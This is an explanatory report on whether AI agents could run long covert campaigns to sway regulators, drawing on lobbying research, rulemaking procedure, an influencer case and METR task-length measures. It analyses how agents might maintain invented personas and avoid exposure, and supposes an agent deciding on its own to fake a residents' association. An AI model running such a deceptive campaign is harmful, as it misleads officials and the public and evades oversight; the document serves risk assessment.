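# Could AI agents run long covert campaigns to influence government regulation?

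## The basic concepts: covert influence, regulatory decisions and AI agents

A covert influence campaign is a planned series of actions meant to change a decision or an opinion while hiding who is behind the actions or that they are coordinated. Companies, governments and political groups have long run such campaigns, mostly by paying people to do the work. AI agents could do much of this work instead. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools and memory so that it can take many actions in a row towards a goal. A company with money at stake in a regulation might use a group of agents to try to get it changed. Whether that would succeed depends on how agencies reach their decisions, how much officials can find out about the people who contact them, and how long agents can keep to a plan.

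### Lobbying and covert influence

Trying to influence a public decision is ordinary and usually lawful. The *Revised Recommendation of the Council on Transparency and Integrity in Lobbying* (2024) from the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies, calls lobbying a legitimate way to take part in public decisions. It defines lobbying broadly, as any action that promotes the actor's interests in such a decision and is aimed at officials, the media or a wider audience.

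Disclosure laws tend to be narrower. According to the OECD's *Lobbying in the 21st Century*, the usual legal definition of lobbying is a spoken or written communication between a lobbyist and an official. Similarly, the American *Lobbying Disclosure Act* covers communications to certain officials on a client's behalf about, among other things, the adoption of a federal rule, but it exempts written comments filed in a public proceeding. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), most senior career civil servants are not covered officials, so talking to the career staff who draft a rule generally does not count. Grassroots lobbying, in which an organisation gets members of the public to contact officials, is also generally unregulated, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Lobbying Disclosure Act at 20*. A company can therefore put a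 good deal of pressure on a rule without concealing anything and without any of it appearing in a lobbying report.

*Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "influence operation" for any attempt to sway what an audience thinks through secrecy or deception, regardless of who runs it or whether the message is true. A campaign can be covert in three ways, and many combine them.

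The sponsor of a campaign may be hidden. Lyon and Maxwell (2004), in *Astroturf*, give the example of People for the West!, which presented itself as a grassroots campaign for western American communities but in 1992 drew 96% of its funding from corporate sponsors, including mining companies. Companies can also fund groups in less visible ways. Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2021), in *Hall of Mirrors*, studied legal but hard-to-trace grants from corporate foundations to nonprofit groups that then comment on the same rules as the donor. A Monsanto executive, in a leaked email about defending the company's weedkiller Roundup, called "keeping Monsanto in the background" the key to protecting the credibility of the information.

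A campaign may hide its coordination even when every participant is real. Lyon and Maxwell quote the head of a public relations firm whose callers offered to write people's letters for them, then varied the stamps, envelopes and stationery so that the letters looked spontaneous. *Puppets or partners?* (February 2026) describes a newer version, "cyborg propaganda", in which real people post centrally coordinated, AI-written text from their own accounts.

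The participants may instead be personas, which are invented identities, each with a name and a history, that accounts present as real people. *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (2023) describes how a single actor with enough personas can pass for many unconnected people who each hold a sincere opinion.

Astroturfing means making an organised, paid-for campaign look like spontaneous support from ordinary people, and it can use any of these methods. *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world* (Schoch, Keller and colleagues, 2022) studies the online form, in which a political actor imitates genuine citizens by giving people incentives to spread its messages.

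A covert campaign can do damage even if every statement in it is true, and Lyon and Maxwell's model of lobbying explains why. In the model, a decision-maker wants the strictness of a policy, *p*, to match the true harm, θ, which is equally likely to be low or high. Her loss is (p − θ)². An interest group knows the true harm but prefers a policy that differs from it by δ, so its loss is (p − θ − δ)². Lobbying also has a cost, so the group lobbies only when the outcome matters enough to it, and the decision-maker can infer the true harm from whether it lobbies.

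Suppose harm is either 0 or 1, and the group leans towards leniency, with δ = −1. If harm is 0, getting *p* = 0 instead of *p* = 1 cuts the group's loss by 3, from 4 to 1. If harm is 1, the same change cuts its loss by only 1, from 1 to 0. At a lobbying cost of 2, the group speaks up only when harm is 0, so its lobbying is reliable evidence that harm is 0. Now suppose a company secretly pays 1.5 of the cost. The group then speaks up in both cases, and a decision-maker who doesn't know about the payment chooses *p* = 0 every time. Her average loss is 0.5, but it would have been 0.25 if she had ignored the group and chosen the midpoint.

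A covert campaign can mislead an agency without anyone lying about emissions or jobs. Bertrand and colleagues make the same point about nonprofits. Even if a grant never changes what a group writes, an agency that doesn't know about the grant misinterprets the group's decision to write. An agency that suspects hidden payments has to give less weight to honest groups as well as sponsored ones.

### How a rule gets made

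Rulemaking is the procedure by which a public agency proposes, consults on, adopts and defends a binding rule. It matters more than its low profile suggests because specialist agencies work out most of the detail of American policy (Dudley, 2021, *Engaging in the Rulemaking Process*). Procedures differ between countries, and the US federal procedure is unusually well documented.

An invented case will serve throughout. A manufacturer owns several plants that emit a harmful vapour. A federal agency proposes a limit that would oblige the company to fit new control equipment at every plant within three years. The company wants a looser limit or a later deadline, and the agency will take 18 months to get from the published proposal to the final rule. ATF, the federal firearms regulator, divides the standard procedure into ten steps in ATF's *Federal Rulemaking Process*. Grouped by who decides,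 and with dates for the manufacturer's rule, they come to this:

| Stage | Time | Who decides | What they rely on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting the proposal | Before month 1 | Agency staff and leadership, then White House reviewers | The statute, technical studies, conversations with interested parties |
| Public consultation | Months 1–2 | No one yet; anyone may comment | The proposal and its supporting analysis |
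| Staff analysis | Months 3–13 | Career staff, who recommend changes | Comments, the agency's own data, estimates of cost and benefit |
| Approval and White House review | Months 14–17 | Agency leadership, then White House reviewers | The draft final rule, the cost-benefit analysis, other agencies' views, the President's priorities |
| Signature or vote | Month 18 | The agency's head, or the members of a commission | Staff recommendations, legal advice, replies to comments |
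| Review after publication | After month 18 | Courts; sometimes Congress | For courts, the agency's written record and the law |

Outsiders can reach an agency before it proposes a rule. According to the Federal Register's *The Rulemaking Process* (2013), agencies gather information early through informal conversations with interested people and organisations, and may publish an advance notice asking for views. Once the proposal is out, the agency typically allows at least 30 days for comment and must review what it receives, according to the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026). The law does not require the agency to decide by the number of comments on each side, so ten thousand identical objections to the emissions limit bind it no more than one does, though they may well worry a political appointee.

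The White House reviewers work in the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), which examines significant rules before publication, both as proposals and in final form. They check the cost-benefit analysis and whether the rule fits the President's preferences, which currently include a "ten-for-one" policy on new regulations. Under a president who wants fewer rules, the manufacturer may get its way without a campaign, so a campaign would have less to add.

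A judge can strike down a rule if the agency acted arbitrarily, exceeded its authority, violated a constitutional right or skipped a required procedure. Even if the manufacturer makes officials want a weaker limit, those officials still need reasons that they can write down and defend against an environmental group's lawyers. A campaign built on technical argument could supply many more such reasons than one built on volume, and much of that work would look exactly like ordinary, open participation.

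### What an AI agent is and how it keeps going

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes agents in *Effective context engineering for AI agents* as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". The model receives a goal and a list of tools, such as web search, email and a file store. It writes a request to use one of them. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the text the model reads next. The model then writes another request, and the loop continues until the model ends the task or a person stops it.

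The loop is limited by the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Recall gets worse as the window fills. Each new session also starts blank, which Anthropic's engineers called the core challenge of long-running agents in a passage quoted in VentureBeat's *Anthropic says it solved the long-running AI agent problem*. They use three techniques to work around these limits. With compaction, the model summarises a nearly full window and starts a fresh one from the summary. With note-taking, the agent writes to files outside the window and reads them back later; a Claude model playing Pokémon kept running tallies over thousands of game steps this way. With sub-agents, a lead agent keeps the overall plan and assigns narrow jobs to other agents, each of which may work through tens of thousands of tokens (the word fragments that models process) and return a summary of one or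 two thousand.

Together, these let an agent recover from failures, resume where it left off and work for "hours, days, or weeks", as the software engineer Addy Osmani writes in *Long-running Agents* (2026). For the manufacturer, a lead agent might keep the rulemaking calendar and a file on the arguments made so far, while sub-agents read new filings and draft technical responses. All of this is lawful office work, but the same arrangement could also keep a set of personas consistent.

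Osmani lists familiar faults of agents designed for a single session: they forget, declare unfinished tasks complete, and reintroduce errors they fixed nine turns earlier. In programming, a test will often catch such errors, but no similar test would catch an agent that contradicts in month 9 what a persona told an official in month 4. These weaknesses change from one model to the next. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes adding context resets because Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, ended tasks early as its context window filled, and it warns that such workarounds become outdated as models improve. Researchers track the general trend with the time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human needs.

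### Misuse, and agents that act on their own

If the manufacturer's executives order a covert campaign and agents carry it out, that is misuse, meaning harm done because a person directs an AI system towards it. An AI system that set out to change a regulation for goals nobody had given it would be a different problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, separates the two, classing manipulation under malicious use and loss of control under malfunctions. Based on evidence published before December 2025, the report judged that AI systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control, and that the use of AI for manipulation was documented but not yet widespread.

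*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) further divides misuse into bad actors deploying their own agents and bad actors hijacking someone else's. The manufacturer belongs in the first group, for which the paper identifies cyberattacks, not lobbying, as the main current concern.

The distinction affects which safeguards are available. Developers can counter misuse by training a model to refuse and by closing accounts that show signs of abuse, and the law can punish the company responsible. If an AI system pursues its own aims, there is no client to prosecute. A case between these two may turn out to be common: an executive tells an agent to get the limit relaxed without saying how, and the agent decides on its own to invent a residents' association. The manufacturer example assumes the simpler case, in which people at the company want the campaign and want it hidden.

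### Three questions about feasibility

Whether such a campaign is feasible comes down to three questions. Can the agents execute it? Does it stay hidden long enough? Does it change the decision? Goldstein and colleagues split the problem in a similar way, into a chain in which someone must build a capable model, the propagandist must get access to it, the content must reach its audience, and the audience must respond. For a regulatory decision the expected effect is:

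**P(executed) × P(hidden until the decision) × the resulting change in the probability of the wanted decision**

The second and third terms assume that the earlier steps have succeeded. As a made-up example, suppose the agents have a 50% chance of completing the campaign, a completed campaign has a 40% chance of staying hidden for 18 months, and a hidden one raises the chance of a weaker limit from 30% to 40%. The expected effect is then 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.02, or two percentage points. Three moderate factors multiply to a small effect, but it could still tempt somebody. If the weaker limit saves the company $200 million, two percentage points are worth $4 million before any penalty.

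The fair baseline for the last factor is what the manufacturer would have achieved by lobbying openly. A second comparison is with a covert campaign run by human consultants. Uplift is how much more a person can achieve with an AI system than with the other means available. It can be low even when the campaign works, if a public relations firm would have done as well for a similar price.

The formula also gives a value of zero to a campaign that is exposed, meaning that someone discovers it is coordinated, deceptive or secretly sponsored. In practice, exposure could leave the company worse off than if it had stayed silent, because it could discredit the company's honest arguments too. It could also come after officials have already accepted those arguments on their merits. The danger continues after month 18, because a legal challenge may still be under way.

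Most importantly, the factors affect one another. More letters, meetings and personas may move the decision further, but each one is another chance to get caught. Suppose every visible action adds 0.05 percentage points to the chance of a weaker limit and carries a 0.5% risk of exposing the whole campaign. Suppose also that execution is certain and that exposure cancels the effect. With 100 actions, the campaign stays hidden 61% of the time and the expected effect is about 3.0 points. The effect peaks at roughly 3.7 points with 200 actions, then falls to 2.7 with 400, because the campaign stays hidden only 13% of the time. Agents make additional actions almost free, but this doesn't change the result unless they also lower the risk of each action. In practice, the risks of different actions are linked, because investigators who find one false persona can look for others with the same habits.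 Anyone who obtained the notes that let agents work for months would also have good evidence of the campaign.

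## How private interests change regulatory decisions, and how often they succeed

Human lobbyists already do nearly everything the manufacturer would ask of its agents, and political scientists have tried to measure how well they do it. The industry is large. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026) cites a count of 13,699 federal lobbyists in the United States in 2025, of whom 3,570 reported working on AI issues. Eleven big technology companies spent more than $105 million on federal lobbying that year, according to *AI Boom on K Street* (Moore, 2026). The true totals are higher, especially for rulemaking. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) points out that many of the lawyers and engineers who handle a company's regulatory business don't have to register as lobbyists.

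### The main routes to a decision

Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, argue that most lobbying in Congress is not a matter of buying or persuading officials. The sums are too small to buy votes. They cite an estimate that farm groups raised their campaign contributions by only $180 in exchange for votes on the 1985 farm bill. Lobbyists also spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them, which makes little sense if they are trying to change minds.

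They argue instead that lobbyists help their allies. A legislator cares about many issues and has too few staff hours for all of them, while a lobbyist specialises in one or two. The lobbyist can supply policy analysis, information about what other players will do, and labour such as drafting a speech or an amendment. The legislator's opinions stay the same, but she gets more done on the lobbyist's issue.

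Hall and Deardorff compare this help from lobbyists to a matching grant, because the legislator has to put in effort to use it. An amendment has no effect until she proposes it and an aide gathers support. As a made-up example, suppose the aide has ten hours for the issue and can use four hours of outside preparation in each. The lobbyist's first 40 hours of work are then useful, but any more are wasted unless the aide takes time from something else.

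The theory is about legislators, but it applies fairly well to agency staff, who are also short of time. They need facts that the manufacturer has, such as what the control equipment costs and how long it takes to install. A staff engineer who already suspects that a three-year deadline is too tight can use a detailed alternative with draft regulatory text, but a colleague who thinks the deadline is generous probably won't.

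Offering this help early and informally requires access, which companies often get by hiring former officials. Tanglis and O'Grady give the example of a former chairman of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission. His consulting firm now represents a data centre trade group in the stakeholder process of a regional electricity market that the commission oversees. Former officials know how the staff think and which arguments have failed before.

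Companies also look for allies with a better public image. When telephone companies campaigned against a 3% excise tax on phone service, they paid for the whole campaign and recruited consumer groups and organisations representing Mexican-Americans, who said their communities had unusually high long-distance bills. A member of the coalition told Baumgartner and colleagues that the campaign needed "a human face". The recruited groups did want the tax removed, but the campaign failed during the period of the study. There is some evidence that broad coalitions help in rulemaking. The political scientist Maraam Dwidar, whose work features in the Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy*, finds that agencies change rules in response to comments, especially comments from coalitions of diverse organisations. Companies that use astroturfing try to get this benefit by faking broad support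 instead of recruiting real allies.

Private interests can also commission research. If an engineering firm shows that the control equipment costs twice what the agency assumed, its finding directly changes the cost-benefit analysis. Hall and Deardorff note that reports from public interest groups tend to get more favourable press coverage than those from corporations and trade associations, which gives a company a reason to pay for research that someone else will publish.

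A company can also threaten to sue. Under the Clean Air Act, which governs many American emissions rules, a court will generally hear only objections that someone raised in reasonable detail during the comment period. A long technical comment therefore also prepares for a lawsuit, and agency lawyers read it that way. The agency may extend a deadline to avoid a case it could lose. This tactic requires a real plaintiff with a real plant, so personas don't help.

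If these methods work year after year, the result may be regulatory capture. George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. The logic is that a few firms each have a lot at stake, while the public's losses are divided among many people. If a weaker limit saves the manufacturer $200 million and costs each of a million residents $300, the residents lose more in total, but hardly any of them will spend a week reading the proposal.

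In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss argue that scholars diagnose capture too readily. They reserve the word for regulation that industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly directs away from the public interest. To demonstrate capture, a researcher has to establish what the public interest required, that policy moved away from it towards industry's interest, and that industry sought the change by means that could plausibly have caused it. A single weakened emissions limit wouldn't meet this standard, and a company may win because the agency miscalculated.

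### How often lobbying works

Famous scandals are a poor guide to the usual effect of lobbying, so Baumgartner and colleagues studied a random sample of issues. They drew organisations from lobbying disclosure reports, giving more active ones a higher chance of selection, and asked a lobbyist at each to name the federal issue they had dealt with most recently. This produced 98 issues, some huge and some obscure. The researchers interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002 and followed each issue for four years.

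Policy had not changed on almost seven in ten issues after two years, or on about six in ten after four. When it did change, the change was more often large than modest. Money was a poor predictor of who won. The side that spent more on lobbying got its preferred outcome on 52% of issues. Across eight kinds of resource, including campaign contributions and allies in government, the side with more won between 45% and 56% of the time, and none of these figures was statistically distinguishable from chance. According to the publisher's summary of *Lobbying and Policy Change*, resources explain under 5% of the difference in success.

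These correlations don't show that money is useless. Groups commit more resources when they face a serious fight, which could hide the benefit of spending. Rich and poor groups are often on the same side, so they share the same result. Existing policy also reflects earlier lobbying, so a wealthy industry that wins only half of its new fights may have won the important ones decades ago.

The sample also undercounts issues that only an agency handles, which matters because Dwidar and Thomas (2024) describe administrative policymaking as the setting for most policy decisions and most lobbying. Studies of rulemaking find a clearer advantage for business. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) examined over 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001, and found that business commenters influenced the content of final rules while other commenters did not. Business had more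 influence when it submitted a larger share of the comments.

White House review shows a similar pattern. In *Influence and the Administrative Process*, Haeder and Yackee (2015) studied more than 1,500 rules that underwent this review. Lobbying was associated with changes to the rule, and a change was more likely when only business groups lobbied. There was no such effect when only public interest groups lobbied. Political attention also seems to matter. Yackee (2006) examined 40 rules and 1,444 comments in *Assessing Inter-Institutional Attention to and Influence on Government Regulations* and found that attention from Congress constrained interest groups' influence, but attention from the President did not.

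This evidence is also observational, so business comments may succeed because they contain better data, or because they ask for changes that the agency was already inclined to make. Either explanation would be a reason to expect less from a campaign that relied on invented citizens, since they would add comments from outside business without adding data. Still, the manufacturer's prospects look better than the results from Congress suggest, because it has a narrow request about a technical rule that few people are watching, and those are roughly the conditions in which business does best.

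### A covert campaign run by people

A recent case of hidden influence in the fight over AI chip exports relied on humans. The US government restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and in January 2026 President Trump formally approved sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chip. Some Republican lawmakers objected. On November 16, 2026, Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* described more than a year of posts on X in which over 80 influencers linked to articles that mostly favoured the AI industry. Some of the articles defended the chip sales. Others called Anthropic and OpenAI "woke" or argued against regulation. Model Republic is published by the Midas Project, an AI safety and transparency watchdog with a stake in the debate, but it released the data behind the article.

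The technical evidence is fairly strong. The influencers' shortened links passed through an intermediate web address containing a code for the creator and the campaign. Philip Dowdell, who wrote the article, found over 8,000 posts with such links, most unrelated to AI, and at least two dozen campaigns about AI. Many of the links ended in a tag naming Urban Legend, an influencer marketing company, as the source of the traffic. An archived copy of Urban Legend's software from 2023 contained terms under which the company pays creators for results such as clicks and sign-ups. Some of the articles also showed signs of payment, as one website had labelled four of its five promoted pieces as sponsored.

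Dowdell inferred the rest, writing that the influencers were "likely" paid, although Cybernews' *Paid influencers pushed Nvidia’s China chip sales while attacking AI critics* reports payment as a fact. The clients are mostly unknown. One post described itself as an advertisement and named Build American AI, a political group that does not reveal its donors and has links to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Other campaigns promoted articles by an adviser to a similar group, Innovation Council Action. The investigators found no conclusive evidence connecting Nvidia to the arrangements, according to TechRadar's *Influencers were paid to back Donald Trump's Nvidia AI chip export*.

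Urban Legend declined to comment, according to Model Republic. TechRadar says that Urban Legend, Nvidia and the two political groups did not respond. Cybernews reports that the influencers' new links began to pass through a different web address after the Midas Project contacted Urban Legend. Model Republic's *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers* describes a separate network of more than 400 apparently fake accounts that took Nvidia's side. When asked about this network, Nvidia said that it had recently become aware of the accounts and had not managed to identify their source.

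Nobody has shown that the influencers changed a decision. Many of the posts about the H200 appeared in the two weeks after its approval, so at most they helped to protect a policy the administration had already chosen. An earlier burst of posts had mixed results. In January 2026 about a dozen conservative influencers used very similar words to attack the AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill to give Congress a say over chip exports. Model Republic's *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* noted that two of them had made the same rare typo, a lower-case L for the I in "AI", but stressed that it could not prove payment. David Sacks, then the White House's lead official on AI, publicly endorsed one of the posts. But the bill's Republican sponsor, Brian Mast, used the typo to ridicule the influencers, the Daily Caller News Foundation reported.

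### What holds campaigns back

Large companies usually have the money. In Baumgartner and colleagues' data, corporations spent an average of about $1.05 million each on lobbying, compared with $178,000 for citizens' groups. Influencers cost much less. Model Republic reports that another marketing firm paid $1,000 or more per post in a 2025 campaign about soft drinks. At $1,000 per post, one post from each of 80 influencers would cost $80,000, and the manufacturer has $200 million at stake.

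Kim (2019) reports that only around 12% of public firms lobby, that these are significantly bigger than the rest, and that political activity tends to persist from year to year. This suggests that starting to lobby is expensive, partly because firms have to learn the procedure and pay specialists to follow it. AI agents could make that part much cheaper. They may therefore mainly bring in firms that don't lobby now, more than they strengthen those that already do.

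More labour would help the manufacturer with some jobs, such as checking every assumption in the agency's cost model. But there is little sign that adding lobbyists adds influence overall. The Sunlight Foundation's *Who has a say in Washington* (2014) found that the share of significant policy changes that policy historians credited to interest groups has shown little sign of increase since the 1960s, despite a dramatic rise in the number of organisations and lobbyists. Perhaps the new lobbyists cancelled one another out, in which case a company that adopted AI agents before its opponents could still gain for a while. Or perhaps officials, like the aide with ten hours, can only use so much help, and even a big lead in labour would then make little difference.

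Officials' attention is a firmer limit, and cheap labour mostly makes it worse, since everyone can send more material to the same number of readers. Rulemaking is a partial exception, because an agency has to respond to significant comments however busy its staff are. A company with tireless technical help can therefore force the agency to do more work, which could cause a delay that suits a manufacturer wanting a later deadline.

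Trust is even harder to build. According to Hall and Deardorff, lying can ruin a lobbyist on Capitol Hill, and legislators usually know what a group wants from its past testimony and reports. An agent can invent a past for a persona, but the persona won't have a record of giving officials sound advice. Covert campaigns get around this by paying people who are already trusted. The influencers who supported the chip sales had about 14 million followers between them, while a new AI persona would start with none.

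Paying trusted people to spread a message risks exposure, because they may talk about the arrangement. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* summarises a WIRED investigation into a campaign by Build American AI. Marketing agencies allegedly offered creators thousands of dollars per video. Some creators refused because the political message made them uncomfortable, and people involved in the outreach described it to reporters. AI agents would be less likely to refuse on such grounds and would leave fewer human witnesses, so cheap AI labour would make this kind of campaign easier to staff and to keep secret.

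Opposing lobbies may be the most important limit. Baumgartner and colleagues think resources predict so little in large part because when one side mobilises, its rivals notice and do the same. AI won't remove this limit, because the rivals can use it too. An environmental group with a sixth of the company's budget might gain more from a cheap AI analyst than the company does.

Secrecy could help a campaign avoid opposition, since opponents can't respond to pressure they don't know about, and Haeder and Yackee's results suggest that business does well when it lobbies alone. But only quiet campaigns get this advantage. A fake residents' association that holds press conferences will provoke real environmental groups, even if they never learn who is paying for it. It may also draw in Congress, whose attention seems to reduce the influence of interest groups. For a technical rule, a few plausible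 experts with a hidden sponsor look more dangerous than thousands of personas campaigning publicly.

### How much a hidden campaign might add

No study measures how much a hidden campaign adds to what open lobbying would achieve. The correlations that Baumgartner and colleagues report give at least a rough idea of how large that effect might be.

In the study, the correlation between a side's total lobbying spending and its success was between 0.03 and 0.10, depending on the measure of success, and was never statistically significant. The correlation between success and having allies in the middle ranks of government, such as committee chairs and senior department officials, was between 0.10 and 0.18. If half of all sides have an advantage and half of all sides win, a correlation of 0.10 means that 55% of the sides with the advantage win, compared with 45% of the others. On that assumption,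 heavy spending seems to raise a side's win rate by at most about 10 percentage points, while sides with well-placed allies win about 10 to 18 points more often than sides without them. If all resources together explain less than 5% of the variation in success, their correlation with success is below about 0.22, and the gap in win rates would be at most about 22 points.

On this basis, a rise of 10 points, from 30% to 40%, is a reasonable illustration for the manufacturer. It is probably somewhat high for a company that already lobbies well, because the covert work would repeat much of what its own staff say openly. It could be too low for an obscure rule with no organised opposition. The conversion is also crude, because the underlying data are correlations, mostly from issues that involved Congress, and describe open lobbying from more than 20 years ago.

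A gain of 0 to 20 points seems plausible. Under the earlier made-up assumptions of a 50% chance of completing the campaign and a 40% chance of keeping it hidden, the expected gain is 0 to 4 points, worth up to $8 million to the company before any penalty. A campaign that found a serious error in the agency's cost estimate might gain more than 20 points, but the company could submit that finding under its own name.

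## Planning and persistence over months of work

The estimated value of the manufacturer's hidden campaign relied on an invented figure, a 50% chance that its agents complete the work. Current models can draft a competent technical comment in minutes. The true chance could be closer to 5% or to 90%, depending mostly on whether agents can keep hundreds of such pieces of work consistent and aimed at the same result for 18 months.

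### What the campaign demands

Between sessions, the company's goal exists only in the agents' notes, so the notes must preserve it each time a new session starts. After the agents have summarised them a few hundred times, the notes may instead describe something easier to count, such as meetings held.

The notes also have to record promises. If someone on the company's side tells an agency engineer in month 2 to expect installation data by month 5, the data has to arrive by then and match what the company has said elsewhere. The notes have to record any invented stories too, so that later statements stay consistent with them.

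Plans also go out of date. Suppose in month 7 the agency's staff drop the single limit and start drafting a scheme in which plants trade emission permits. Most of the agents' arguments about the limit would then be useless, and a few might hurt the company. The agents would have to notice the change and abandon work that had been going well.

The agents would get little feedback. During the eleven months of staff analysis, silence could mean that the staff agree, that they never read the material or that they have become suspicious. Waiting is often the best move, but software that runs in a loop until its task ends is poorly suited to it.

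Finally, the agents have to recognise which mistakes are irreversible before making them. Human lobbying teams struggle with all of this too, since staff leave and people forget what they promised. But a company that lobbies openly can usually apologise for an inconsistency and carry on, while the same mistake can expose a covert campaign.

### How METR measures the length of tasks

METR, an AI evaluation nonprofit in Berkeley, publishes the best-known measure of how much work an agent can do unaided. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt its tasks. The geometric mean of their successful times becomes the length of each task, although METR relies on estimates for some. It then launches six runs of an AI agent on each task, looks for runs that gamed the scoring, and fits a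 curve relating success to task length:

**success = 1 / (1 + (t/T)^β)**

Here *t* is the human time, *T* is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve gives an 80% success rate.

A 40-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can run, and agents usually finish much faster than people do. Success also varies between tasks of the same length, so an agent with that horizon wouldn't have an even chance on every 40-hour task. GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on around a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project, so an experienced employee would often be quicker.

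Measured time horizons rose fast in 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the longest 50% horizon in January was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. Its 95% confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because it had solved most of the tasks that could have shown its limits. By May, when METR added Claude Mythos Preview, it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives Mythos Preview's 80% horizon as four hours.

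METR introduced longer and more open-ended tasks in November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that, on the new tasks, models including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish work that takes a person about a week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The figure presumably follows the usual measure, the length of task that models complete 50% of the time. If the length they complete 80% of the time is still about a quarter of that, it would be around ten hours.

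These numbers are less certain than they appear. Most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. The choice of tasks also affects the trend. When METR (2026) enlarged an earlier suite in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The 80% figure also depends partly on the 50% one. METR (2026) explains that the curve has too few parameters to fit its two ends separately, so a model that gets better at very hard tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon.

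### Does the risk of failure stay constant?

Even a horizon of a week is far short of 18 months, so judging a campaign means extrapolating. The simplest way comes from Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work, however far it has got. This chance is called the hazard, and if it is constant, success decays like a radioactive isotope:

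**success = 2^(−t/T)**

Doubling the length of a task then squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. Ord suggested that this happens because long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and because agents recover poorly from earlier mistakes.

The model fitted METR's first results about as well as METR's own curve, with one parameter instead of two. It predicts that the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon. METR measured a ratio of 0.25 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best AI model at the time. The model fitted human results less well. People succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks, so the model predicts a 6% success rate on 12-hour tasks, but their actual rate was above 20%.

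Hamilton (2026) then refitted the data with a Weibull curve, which lets the hazard change as a task goes on:

**success = 2^(−(t/T)^k)**

The hazard is constant if *k* is 1 and falls as the task goes on if *k* is below 1. Hamilton estimated *k* at 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people, which would mean that people's risk of failure falls much faster during a task. This persuaded Ord, who withdrew the assumption of a constant hazard in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. But the Weibull curve fitted no better overall than METR's.

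The curves are close together around the 50% horizon and far apart elsewhere. Take an agent with a horizon of 40 hours and a task of 1,000 hours, which is roughly what a consultant would put in over 18 months at 13 hours a week:

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Chance of success at 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 13 hours | 35 minutes | 3 in 100 million |
| Weibull, *k* = 0.6 | 6 hours | 2 minutes | 0.8% |
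| METR's curve, β = 1 | 10 hours | 24 minutes | 4% |

A person with the same 40-hour horizon and Hamilton's human value of *k* would have about a 10% chance. The last column extrapolates far beyond the data, so it mainly shows how much the estimates depend on the choice of curve.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes a more basic problem with inferring a declining hazard from these curves. Suppose that half of all tasks are easy for an agent, with a half-life of ten hours, half are hard, with a half-life of one hour, and the hazard is constant within each task. The average success rate is then 41% on four-hour tasks and 29% on eight-hour tasks, while a single constant hazard that gave 41% at four hours would give only 17% at eight. The hazard appears to decline only because nearly all the successes on longer tasks come from the easy kind.

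Repeated runs can help separate these explanations. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time overall. If every task is equally hard for it, two runs of the same task will both succeed 25% of the time. If it always solves half the tasks and never solves the others, both runs will succeed 50% of the time. Zhao applied this idea to METR's data and found no evidence that the hazard declines within a task. For five leading models in the older data, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, the results suggested that the hazard rises on average. In the newer data, this finding disappeared when Zhao kept only the tasks with measured human times.

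Zhao's method relies on assumptions that the data can't verify, and its results have a less worrying interpretation, which is that long tasks may get harder for AI faster than they do for people. For the manufacturer, the dispute is about whether a campaign that has gone well for six months is now more likely to succeed, or has built up small contradictions that no one has noticed yet.

### A campaign with 40 critical steps

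Much of a campaign splits into independent pieces, so it isn't really one 1,000-hour task, just as METR wouldn't count 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as one. If an agent botches its summary of one public comment, another can redo it. The number of steps on which the whole campaign depends matters more than its total length.

Suppose a campaign has 40 steps, such as filing the main technical comment, meeting the White House reviewers and answering the agency's revised cost estimate. If each step succeeds independently 95% of the time, the chance that all 40 succeed is 0.95^40, or 13%. At 99% each, it is 67%. The constant-hazard model assumes that an agent is equally likely to fail at any point in a task. Under that model, an agent that succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person 40 hours would succeed 95% of the time on steps that take a person about three hours, and 99% of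 the time on steps that take 35 minutes.

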